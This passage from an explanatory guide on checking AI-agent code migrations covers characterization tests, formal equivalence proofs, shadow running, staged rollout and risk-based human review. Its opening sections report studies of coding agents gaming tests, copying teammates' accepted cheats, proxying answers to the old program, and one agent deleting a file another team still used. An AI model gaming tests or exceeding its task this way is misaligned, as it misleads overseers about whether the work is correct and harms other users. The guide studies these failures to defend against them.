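| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but even a low rate adds up in a large migration. Bun had 1,448 files to translate, so cheating on 0.8% of them would affect about 12 files, and cheating on 4.1% would affect about 59. This is only a rough illustration, because translating a file may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do. The rates also include cheating unrelated to tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

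We have little evidence about how often agents tamper with tests in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, 45 of which involve test tampering. Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed.

The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) are closer to a migration, because many agents work on related tasks and can see one another's results. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected value, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to write special cases for test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

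One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 33% of its agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated. This is worrying because many software teams have the same rule.

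Cheating also spread between agents, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the team's record still cheated. A team that rejects an agent's shortcut should therefore also remove it from anything other agents read.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the set-up.

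The faulty tests in these experiments were deliberate, but characterization tests can easily have the same flaw by accident. If someone records the old outputs without setting the program's clock to a fixed date, the tests will require bills to carry the date of the recording, and a correct port will fail them on any other day. An agent that has to make every test pass then has a reason to cheat. The team can catch many of these faulty tests by running them against the old program on a different day. It should also give agents a way to report a test as wrong, and have someone read the reports.

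The best defence is to keep some of the tests where agents can't see or edit them. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The late-fee team could record 10,000 bills, give the agent 2,000 to work with, and keep the other 8,000 on a server that the agent can't reach. Code that just looked up memorised fees would pass on the 2,000 and fail on most of the rest.

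Hidden tests need to be replaced, because agents have to see failures in order to fix them, and a case is no longer hidden once the team shows it to an agent. The old program can generate new cases as long as it still runs.

An agent may also find the answers outside the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves an evaluation task with information that it wasn't supposed to have and wouldn't have in the realistic setting. In a port, that information could come from the old program itself. If the agent can still call the old late-fee routine, it could write a new one that passes each balance to the old one and returns the result. This port would match on every input, including the hidden ones, until the company switched off the old platform. For the final test, the team should record the old program's answers in advance and then run the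 new version on a machine that can't access the old one.

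## What can proofs and side-by-side running add to tests?

If the late-fee port passes a test on 10,000 recorded bills, the team knows only that it handles those bills. A proof can cover every possible balance and opening date, including combinations that no customer has ever had. Running the old and new systems side by side covers far fewer cases, but they come from real customers and include inputs that nobody thought to test.

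### What a machine can already rule out

Compilers for many languages prove a simple property of each program they accept. In type checking, the compiler works out what kind of value each expression can produce, and rejects a program that passes a date where a balance belongs. An accepted program can't make that mistake on any input. But if dollars and cents are both plain numbers, the compiler will accept a routine that confuses them. Rust's compiler adds checks on memory, which is why Bun's team moved to it.

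Proving that a program never crashes is harder. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs, which Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, like those Bun's team ran on its parsers. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and took a few weeks.

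Rocq, a proof assistant, checked every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs were too long for anyone to read in full. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

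The late-fee port that rounds would pass a proof of this kind, because an extra cent doesn't crash anything.

### Proving that two routines agree

To catch the extra cent, a proof has to compare the new routine with the old one. Let *b* be the balance in cents, and let `div` be whole-number division, which throws away the remainder. Suppose the two routines are:

```
Old:  opened before 1991:     fee = 0
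      otherwise:              fee = (15 × b) div 1000

New:  opened 1991 or later:   fee = (3 × b) div 200
      otherwise:              fee = 0
```

The proof takes three steps:

1. For accounts opened before 1991, both routines return 0, so only the formulas for later accounts remain.
2. Dividing 3*b* by 200 gives a whole number *q* and a remainder *r* below 200, so 3*b* = 200*q* + *r*. The new fee is *q*.
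3. Multiplying by five gives 15*b* = 1000*q* + 5*r*. Since 5*r* is below 1000, dividing by 1000 also gives *q*, which is the old fee.

No step depended on the particular balance, so the routines agree on every balance. If the new routine rounded instead, its fee would be *q* + 1 whenever *r* was 100 or more. The proof would fail in those cases, which would lead to a counterexample such as a balance of 34 cents.

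The argument assumes that balances are never negative and that numbers can grow without limit. Real programs may break both assumptions. If a customer is 101 cents in credit, the formula gives −1.515 cents, which some languages round to −1 and others to −2. If both routines store whole numbers in 32 bits, 15 × *b* becomes too large at a balance of about $1.43 million, while 3 × *b* still fits up to about $7.16 million. Between those balances the routines can disagree even though the algebra is right. A proof about running code therefore has to account for the computer's arithmetic.

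Loops need another technique, because a proof can't go through every repetition when the number of repetitions is unknown. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) gives the example of a function that looks for duplicates in a list. Both versions sort the list and then compare neighbouring items, but the C version counts positions while the Rust version slides a two-item window along the list.

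The proof uses an invariant, a relation between the two programs that is true at the start of every round. The invariant here is that both programs hold the same sorted list and are about to compare the same pair. If the pair matches or the list ends, both stop with the same answer. Otherwise both move on by one item and the invariant is true again, so the proof covers lists of any length.

### How far verified translation has got

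Kim, Ryu and Hong built R2C2, a tool that uses AI agents to write such proofs for C programs translated into Rust. It compiles both versions into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share, so that the proof can describe both in the same terms. An agent writes the program-specific part of the proof, and Rocq checks it.

R2C2 was compared with two earlier tools on 519 C programs translated by a model. VERT combines random tests with a check that follows loops for up to 14 rounds, and RustAssure (2025) explores as many paths through the code as it can within a time limit.

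| Tool | Passed | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

R2C2 proved 94% of the translations, and its passes are stronger evidence than the others' because they cover executions of any length. Translations took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. But the programs averaged only 13.3 lines, and most were textbook algorithms.

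Only three of the 26 reported differences were real translation errors. One appeared only if a text had more than four billion characters, and the other two only if the computer ran out of memory. A team might reasonably have approved all three. The experiment shows that agents can prove that small programs were translated correctly, but with so few errors to find, it doesn't show much about how well the tool would catch bad translations.

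The other 23 differences matter more for legacy code than the researchers' label of "false positives" suggests. In these cases the C program did something the C language leaves undefined, such as adding one to the largest value a signed integer can hold. R2C2 aims to prove refinement, meaning that the new program does only what the old one was allowed to do. Because the language allows anything in these cases, any new behaviour is acceptable. But users may depend on an odd result that the compiled program has returned for thirty years.

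The largest program Kim and colleagues tried was an image-compression library of 312 lines. R2C2 proved the translation of both its public functions, taking 12.6 hours for one and 7.0 for the other. At that rate, a program as long as Bun's original would take about 33,600 hours, or about three weeks with 64 agents working in parallel. A program that long would probably take more time per line, since the library took nearly four minutes a line and the small programs took less than two.

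Unsupported features may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. All seven of R2C2's failures involved features it doesn't support, including ordinary ones such as data structures that refer to themselves. It also handles only a few file operations, which matters for a billing system because such a system mostly reads and writes records. If the old program reads a file in several pieces and the new one reads it all at once, the proof fails even though the result is the same.

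Other projects have narrowed the problem. *Heimdall* (2026) translates eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust, and accepts a translation only if a formal check shows that the two versions are equivalent. The kernel accepts only eBPF programs that it can establish will finish, so they are easier to analyse than most old code. *ForTress* (2026), a system for translating Fortran into Python, audits reusable translation rules instead of each translated program. That could spread the work of checking over many programs, but people still have to confirm that the formal rules match how the two languages behave.

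### What the proof takes for granted

In the duplicate-finding example, nobody proved that the sorting functions sort. R2C2 relies on written descriptions of 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones, and on a formal model of LLVM IR and the computer's memory. If a description or the model is wrong, Rocq can accept a proof even though the program behaves differently from what was proved. The researchers also chose by hand which inputs each proof covers, such as only positive numbers.

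These foundations can have faults. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. Over about 19 hours, another agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

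That is a good result for the proved code, but users run the whole program, and a fault in the unproved layers beneath that code can do as much damage as one in the code itself. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a hostile account, describes how a verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a layer that gives the library access to special processor instructions. A week later, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), on Cryspen's website, that the company was revising its documentation to be more precise about its guarantees.

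The riskiest assumption for the late-fee routine is that the new platform has stored the data correctly. The proof above shows only that the two routines return the same fee given the same balance and opening date, so it holds even if the new platform has stored the wrong opening dates.

### Someone has to read the statement

Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A proof checker rejects bad reasoning however plausible it looks, and no human or AI reviewer can guarantee that. But a program is correct only relative to some statement of what it should do, and the only complete statement of what the late-fee routine should do is the old code.

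An equivalence proof therefore carries over the old program's errors, including the missing cents if the contracts call for ordinary rounding.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line and prove properties of the copies. This led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt memory. A port proved equivalent to CPython would have inherited the faults whose behavior C's rules define. The project's 613,318 lines of Lean cover just 16% of CPython, and the match between each copy and the original C code was tested, not proved.

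The statement being proved can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that was given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model wrote this as a theorem about whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true. A late-fee proof restricted to balances in multiples of two dollars would be just as valid and nearly as useless, because the port that rounds would satisfy it.

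Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in saying that experts are needed, but their examples support the claim. In one benchmark they cite, AI-written models of real systems were almost always valid in form but scored only about 46% on matching the code.

Reading a theorem statement carefully takes time. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the main human bottleneck was preparing the definitions and theorem statements, not the proofs. Staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until an auditor could read them. In a separate project, outside experts formally verified core components of a Succinct product. Gunton examined that work and described strong results for some parts of the product, along with newly discovered gaps.

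The statement to prove about a port, "the new routine returns what the old one does," is much shorter than a full specification. The reader still has to check which inputs it covers, what counts as a result, and what it assumes about everything outside the routine. R2C2 prevents its agents from weakening the final statement, a sensible rule for any team that asks an agent for a proof. Someone in accounts could read the statement for the late-fee port without knowing either programming language, and might notice that it assumes the opening dates are right.

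### Running both versions on real work

*Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved its Messages API from Python to Rust. Smith concludes that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works, and that teams should invest in checking new versions in production.

Shadow running is the safest way to start. Each request goes to both versions. The customer gets the old version's answer, while a script compares the two answers, records any difference and discards the new one. For the late fee, the new system would calculate every bill each night but send none, and the rounding fault would show up on the first night.

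Shadow running can also catch the wrong opening dates, but only if the new system reads its own copy of the records and not the old system's.

Running the old and new versions side by side works best for software that only calculates an answer. A billing system also changes customers' accounts, so if both versions add the late fee to the same account, the customer pays twice. The new version therefore needs its own copy of the database, and the data in that copy can start to differ from the original. One wrong cent in March changes the balance that April's fee depends on, so a single fault may produce hundreds of differences. The team can copy the old database across again each night, but then it will miss faults that build up over several days.

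Outside systems, such as a customer's bank, are harder still because teams can't copy them for the new version to use. Teams usually replace such a system with a stand-in that records what the new version tried to send and returns a prepared reply. This lets them compare the two versions' messages, but it doesn't show how the real bank would respond if the new version's message differed from the old one's.

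Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents carry out multi-step tasks for office workers, is a difficult case for side-by-side running. Brekelmans (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, reports that the team moved the product's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it. A full shadow copy of such a product could carry out each customer's task twice. Two correct versions could also take different steps, because they call AI models whose answers vary. To compare the versions fairly, a team would have to record the models' answers and the results of each action, then replay them to the new version.

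On October 21, 2026, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the product's backend. That is about 135 each, or under four minutes per change in an eight-hour day, so the team could not have relied on people to read everything. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on risky changes, effects in production and cases where the checks disagreed. Brekelmans presents the migration as a success for these methods, but it provides little evidence about how they would work on a system whose developers have left, because the product was less than a year old and the people who built it were still there.

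### What a million clean comparisons show

Suppose the two versions agree in every one of *n* comparisons. If they really disagree on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give at least a 5% chance of such a clean run is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

For a system that handles ten million transactions a day, this means:

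| Clean comparisons | Upper bound on the mismatch rate | Mismatches a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in ten million | 1 |

The true number may well be zero, but a million clean comparisons can't rule out 30 wrong transactions a day. If a team compares every transaction for one period and finds no mismatch, the upper bound is about three mismatches per period, which means three a day after a clean day or three a month after a clean month.

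The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that future requests resemble past ones. Comparisons of billing data often aren't independent. If a million comparisons come from 20,000 accounts, each checked on 50 nights, a fault that affects particular accounts has had only 20,000 chances to appear. The bound is then 3 in 20,000 accounts, which is 50 times weaker than 3 in a million.

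The second assumption fails for anything seasonal. If part of the billing system runs only at the end of the year, a million clean comparisons in June don't test it, and the formula gives no bound. If the team kept last December's records, it can replay them with both systems' clocks set back. A proof would cover the year-end code without waiting for December, but it could not reveal that the new platform had the wrong opening dates. A team that has the resources for both methods therefore has good reason to use them together.

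### Gradual release and the way back

After shadow running, the team can give the new version's answers to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, and raise the share if nothing goes wrong. Differences between the versions now affect customers, but only a few of them. The team should assign customers to the new version rather than individual requests, so that one account doesn't switch between systems from one day to the next.

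Databases also complicate a gradual release, because the two versions must either share records that both can read or each keep its own customers' records. If they share records, the new version can't change the format until the old version is gone. If they keep separate records, anything that needs all the accounts, such as the month-end cross-check, has to combine records from both systems. A 1% release will also include only about 1% of the accounts opened before 1991, so a mistake in the exemption may not show until the share is much larger.

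The last protection is a rollback, a return to the old version. Restoring the old code can take minutes, but it may be impossible to undo what has happened in the business since the change. After three weeks on the new system, for example, customers have received and paid bills, and some have closed their accounts. If the old system has no record of this, switching back would send reminders to people who had already paid. The team can avoid that by copying every change back to the old system for as long as it might need to return. This requires writing and testing a second translation of the data, from the new system to the old, and practising the switch before anyone depends on it.

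Switching to a new system in one large step can go badly wrong, as it did at the British bank TSB in a migration that involved no AI. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new platform provided by its Spanish owner, the bank Sabadell. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2022), the data moved successfully, but the platform soon developed faults that disrupted branches, telephone banking, the website and the mobile app. A check that compared every migrated record with the original could have passed while customers were unable to use their accounts.

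The faults affected many of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and problems continued until December. Fraudsters exploited the confusion. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress. Two regulators also fined it £29.75 million and £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) covers a period that began in December 2015, more than two years before the switch.

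Freshfields, another law firm, points to the bank's decision to move most of its customers to a newly built platform at once, which left it badly exposed if anything major went wrong. Starting with 1% of customers would have put about 52,000 people at risk instead of most of the 5.2 million. It might not have revealed every fault, because a platform that works for 52,000 customers can still fail when the rest are added.

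## Which parts of a change should people still read?

Suppose a team has 40 hours to read a port the size of Bun's. At 400 lines an hour, it can read 16,000 lines, or 1.6% of the total. It could spend those hours on the code where an error would do the most harm, on the instructions the agents followed, on the places where the old and new programs behave differently, or on files picked at random.

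### Sorting by harm and reversibility

A change deserves closer reading when an error in it could do more harm before anyone noticed, or would be harder to undo. A misplaced button on an internal web page does little harm, and a programmer can fix it in minutes. A late fee that is a cent too high also does little harm to any one customer, but the company could bill thousands of customers before anyone complained, and it can't take back the bills it has sent.

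Osmani applies this idea to whole codebases by dividing them into coloured zones. Agents can work freely in green zones, which are well tested and isolated. In yellow zones, someone has to write characterization tests before an agent changes anything. A yellow zone turns green only once those tests exist and the code's owner has reviewed the agent's first changes. Osmani wants a person, not the agent, to decide which code belongs in each zone.

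The team that develops Claude Code uses a classifier to decide whether each change needs approval from nobody, one person or two (Wang, with Osmani and Lunt, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who writes as paddo, says that changes to billing code always need a person.

From June to September 2026, the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The team also uses AI reviewers and staged releases, so these figures don't show how much the sorting contributed. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have had 20% more reverts.

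The AI reviewers in this process are all Claude, which paddo considers the main weakness of the process. In paddo's own projects, 29 of 51 reviews by other companies' models found a serious bug in a change that Claude had already reviewed. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs appeared only after Claude's review. Even so, looking for disagreements between two models is an easy way to find code that a person should read.

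### What happens when low-risk changes skip human review

Meta has published the most detailed results. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that approves some changes without a person. For most AI-written changes, it works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, including code that falls under US law on financial reporting.
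2. A model trained to predict which changes will cause production incidents scores the change. AI tools with a good record can merge changes from the safest half, and most others only from the safest fifth.
3. An AI reviewer has to place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Meta also checks the track record of each set of instructions it gives its code-editing agent. A set qualifies only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and enough merged changes to judge it by. Approved changes then wait before merging so that a person can still reject them.

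RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta reverted the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, and those would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The results show that Meta can recognise safe changes in a codebase with a long record of incidents. Adams and colleagues don't claim that skipping human review made those changes safer, and the results don't establish it.

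The risk score can also direct people to dangerous changes. It flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. Reviewers who read the 1,000 flagged changes would see 60 of the 100 and miss the 40 among the 9,000 unread changes. If they read 1,000 random changes instead, they would see about 10.

Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* quotes similar figures from the software company Intercom, which approves over 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that all its past outages came from changes a person had approved. This is weak evidence against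 human review, because until recently people approved every change at Intercom.

### Finding the risky parts of an unfamiliar system

Sorting changes by risk seems to require knowledge that the late-fee team lacks. The routine looks like a few lines of arithmetic, and nothing in it mentions the cross-checking program in accounts. Kamalı and colleagues warn that a classifier could label a high-risk change as low-risk, so that it doesn't get the careful review it needs.

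The team can recover some of this knowledge without understanding the code. Usage logs record which programs and people use a routine's output. A log of everything that opened the late-fee records in the past 13 months would include the month-end cross-check and any program that runs only once a year.

A dependency map shows which parts of the code rely on which others. Old codebases often lack one, so Anthropic recommends that agents write a script to produce it. But a map of the billing code would miss the cross-check program if that program's only link to billing is reading a file that billing writes.

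Incident history is useful where people change the code often. In an old system it can mislead, because a routine that nobody has changed for 20 years has had no chance to break after a change. Meta guards against this by requiring a minimum number of merged changes before it trusts a record with no incidents.

Whatever remains unknown should count as high risk. Osmani's red zone includes billing, payroll and code that only a few people understand. In a neglected system, that could make almost everything red, and the map would no longer help anyone choose what to read. The team could still rank the red code by how its output is used, which requires knowing the business but not the code. For example, someone in accounts can tell the team that a wrong late fee reaches customers but a wrong heading on an internal report doesn't.

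The sorting rules are also a risk, because loosening them exempts later changes from review. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a process in which these rules count as high-risk code, so a person has to approve any change to them.

### Reading the rules instead of the output

Anthropic advises teams to spend most of their human hours at the start of a migration, on the rulebook that the agents will follow and on a small trial of it. In the trial for the Bun port, one agent translated three files using the rulebook, and another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third agent compared the results and proposed new rules. The trial exposed two critical problems that could otherwise have spread across all 1,448 files.

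Suppose a rule in the billing port's rulebook required agents to convert money with the new language's standard rounding function. Someone in accounts could object to that rule without reading any code, and the team could correct it once, as Sumner did when his agents wrote stubs.

A reader can't tell from the rules where an agent departed from them or what they leave out. A reader couldn't have learned from any general rule that one of Bun's block sizes was 64 instead of 2,048. The exemption for accounts opened before 1991 would also be missing from the rules unless somebody already knew about it.

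Temporal, a software company, gave coding agents written rules when it moved its usage and billing data to a new database. *Using coding agents on a migration* (Oh and Ortman, 2026) reports that the most effective rules contained an exception: make this change here but not there, because of how the billing system works. It also reports that the reason for the exception "took years to learn". The migration left another file of rules out of date. That file still contained instructions to edit files that no longer existed, and no automatic check caught this. Oh and Ortman recommend that each rule name the test that enforces it, so that readers can check whether the rule still applies.

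### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

Before an agent writes any code, a team can also decide what would justify approving the change. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, the agent first writes a plan that lists the files it will change, the risks, and the "Proof", meaning the tests or other results that will show the change works. An engineer questions the plan and approves it, and a technical lead or architect approves riskier plans. For a bug fix, the agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, and someone confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The agent must then fix the code without editing that test.

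The order matters because people who have already seen a finished change may settle for whatever evidence comes with it. If the late-fee port arrives with 500 passing tests, a busy reviewer may not ask whether any of them use an account from 1989. Before the work starts, the team could instead agree on a short list:

- the port matches the old routine on 8,000 recorded bills that the agent has never seen, including accounts opened just before and just after the start of 1991
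- the month-end program in accounts accepts a full set of the new fees
- someone in accounts checks 20 bills for the company's oldest customers, using the opening dates stored on the new platform

A person can read this list in a minute, and someone who doesn't program can improve it. Anthropic's playbook suggests ways to measure whether this kind of planning works, such as counting how often a change needs rework, but it gives no results.

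Even with a plan, reviewers may struggle to follow a large diff. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes Prizm, a tool Salesforce built to help them. The company's code volume had grown by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Yet the time people spent reviewing the largest ones had levelled off or fallen, which Salesforce took as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with them.

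Prizm is designed to reconstruct what the author of a change meant to do. It groups related edits from different files, so that a reviewer can see a change to the server's logic beside the matching change to the web page. It also adds information from work requests, earlier pull requests and past defects. Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures on whether reviewers catch more errors with it. For the late-fee port, Prizm could arrange the old and new code helpfully, but its account of any intention that nobody recorded would only be a guess.

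### Reading only the differences

People can leave the code that behaves the same to the machines and examine only the results that differ. Suppose the team compares 10,000 late bills, 20 of them for accounts opened before 1991, and the port both rounds fractions and loses the exemption. The comparison would produce about 5,000 differences, which is too many to read one by one. Sorted by size and opening date, they fall into two groups:

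| Difference | Bills | Question for accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The new fee is one cent higher | about 4,990 | Does anything depend on cutting off the fraction? |
| The old fee was zero and the new one is not | 20 | Why did these customers pay nothing? |

A reviewer needs to read only a few bills from each group. The smaller group is the more serious one, so the team shouldn't rank groups by size alone. When Temporal compared old and new results, it found a fault of this kind, an overflow that made totals for the largest accounts negative.

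The parts of a change that restructure the code are also worth a person's time. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes experiments on changes to a working company's code. The experimenters removed one check from each finished change and asked agents to verify the result. When the change had only moved code to new files, the agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. In a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored missing old behaviour in only 8 of 51 sessions. In another rewrite, which kept each old check as one matching rule, they succeeded in all 11 sessions. Many sessions reused the same few changes, so the rates could be very different in other code.

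These results suggest that people should concentrate on code the agents have reorganised, and should start from the old version. A reviewer can list every condition in the old routine and then look for each one in the new code. For the late fee, the list contains the rate, the cut-off fractions and the 1991 date. A reviewer who starts from the new code could easily overlook a condition that is missing.

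### What a random sample can find

If a share *p* of files contains a fault and someone reads *n* files at random, the chance that at least one of them contains it is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of files contain a fault, a random sample of 100 files has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty file. If only one of Bun's 1,448 files contains the fault, the chance is about 7% (100/1,448).

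Readers also miss faults. If a reader notices a share *d* of the faults in front of them, *p* becomes *p* × *d* in the formula. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found about two thirds of the faults planted in code they hadn't seen before. The table uses that share, an average of about 700 lines per file, and a reading speed of 400 lines an hour:

| Files read | Hours | Sample includes a fault in 2% of files | Reader notices it | Sample includes a fault in one file | Reader notices it |
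|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 40 | 37% | 27% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 174 | 87% | 74% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 523 | 99.8% | 98% | 21% | 14% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find mistakes that agents make repeatedly, but it will usually miss a mistake they made only once. The figures for what readers notice may also be too high for repeated faults, because they assume an independent chance of noticing the fault in each file. A reader who doesn't know that Rust removes `debug_assert!` lines from release builds will miss the resulting fault in every file.

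A random sample is more useful as a check on the other methods. If a team lets low-risk changes through automatically, it can have a reviewer read 300 of them chosen at random. If the reviewer finds no faults, at most about 1% of the low-risk changes are likely to be faulty, or 1.5% if the reviewer catches only two thirds of faults. The sample has to come from the whole low-risk group, including changes that look too dull to read, because a sample of suspicious changes can't be used to estimate how many of the rest are faulty.

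For a port like Bun's, a team with 40 hours would do better to read the rulebook and the unexplained differences first, then the few files where an error would be hardest to undo. It could spend any remaining time reading a sample of the other files.

### When to delay, shrink or refuse a change

Sometimes reading a change shows that the team isn't ready to approve any of it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, practitioners said they were willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone who would own the code afterwards. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change.

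Delay makes sense when waiting does little harm and the team will learn something in the meantime. If the month-end program runs next week, the late-fee team should wait and see whether it accepts the new fees. Waiting six months would achieve nothing if nobody looks into the 1991 exemption during that time, and the old platform may be expensive or insecure.

If the team can't wait, it can make a smaller change. Quakenbush (2026), in *How to choose the next safe step in application modernization*, advises teams to assess an old application and then choose one bounded step. The late-fee team could move only accounts opened since 2005 and leave the older ones on the old platform for now. The team would have to run two systems for longer, but no customer would lose an exemption that the team doesn't yet understand.

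A team should rebuild its understanding of the code before changing it if the team couldn't undo an error and nobody can say what the correct result would be. Mistral had agents document the Fortran reservoir simulator before migrating it. Osmani recommends writing a short memo before changing any code, listing what calls the code, who owns it, how it behaves in use and which questions remain open. Each claim in the memo should cite a file or record so that readers can check it.

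Some teams can manage without this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of Claude Code's codebase in their head. But that team can quickly switch off a new feature that fails, which wouldn't help a billing team that had already sent out a month of incorrect bills.

Rejecting a change outright is a much smaller loss than it used to be, because an agent can write another version. The work already done on a port is therefore a poor reason to approve it. Krieger discarded two complete ports before he kept the third. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, according to paddo, and the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

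### Predicting the system's behaviour

A team can test its understanding by writing down what the old system will do before running it. One person picks the cases, and the others predict each result and give a reason. For the late-fee routine, the first attempt might look like this:

| Balance and opening year | Team's prediction | Actual fee |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00, 2005 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $101.00, 2005 | $1.52 | $1.51 |
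| $100.00, 1989 | $1.50 | $0.00 |

The team can use each wrong prediction to decide what to investigate next. Random cases alone would make the test too easy, because a small random set would probably include no exempt accounts. The cases should also include the oldest accounts, the largest balances and customers who are in credit.

The team should also predict the effects of a change. On a copy of the whole system, someone could raise every late fee by a cent and ask the others what will break. If nobody mentions the cross-checking program in accounts, the team isn't ready to judge a port that might change the fees in the same way.

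After investigating its mistakes, the team needs new cases, because repeating the old ones would mostly test memory. A team that predicts 20 out of 20 cases correctly could still be wrong about one similar case in seven. Correct predictions also don't show that anyone knows why the code behaves as it does. A team that can predict every fee but can't explain the 1991 exemption should keep the exemption in the port and record that nobody has explained it yet.

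## Who answers for an approved change that nobody understood?

Suppose the late-fee team keeps the 1991 exemption, records that nobody can explain it, and sends the port to Maria, an engineering manager, for approval. She has never worked on the billing code. Her approval could mean that she understands the change, that the company followed its procedure, or that she will answer for whatever happens next.

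When an approver knows a system well, one approval can mean all of these, so teams rarely need to say which they want. With the port, an approval can have some of these meanings without the others. If the new system wrongly charges a late fee to a customer who joined in 1989, an auditor might find a second reviewer, passing tests and a dated approval, which would show that the company followed its procedure. Maria can truthfully say that she never understood the exemption, but she may still have to explain the error to her director and arrange the refund. GitHub would record her approval the same way whichever meaning she had in mind.

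Maria also can't take on all the consequences herself. She could lose her reputation or her job, but the company still pays the refund and the customer still has the trouble of asking for it. In practice, answering for a change means explaining the decision afterwards, helping to put things right and perhaps facing a penalty.

### What the payment card standard requires

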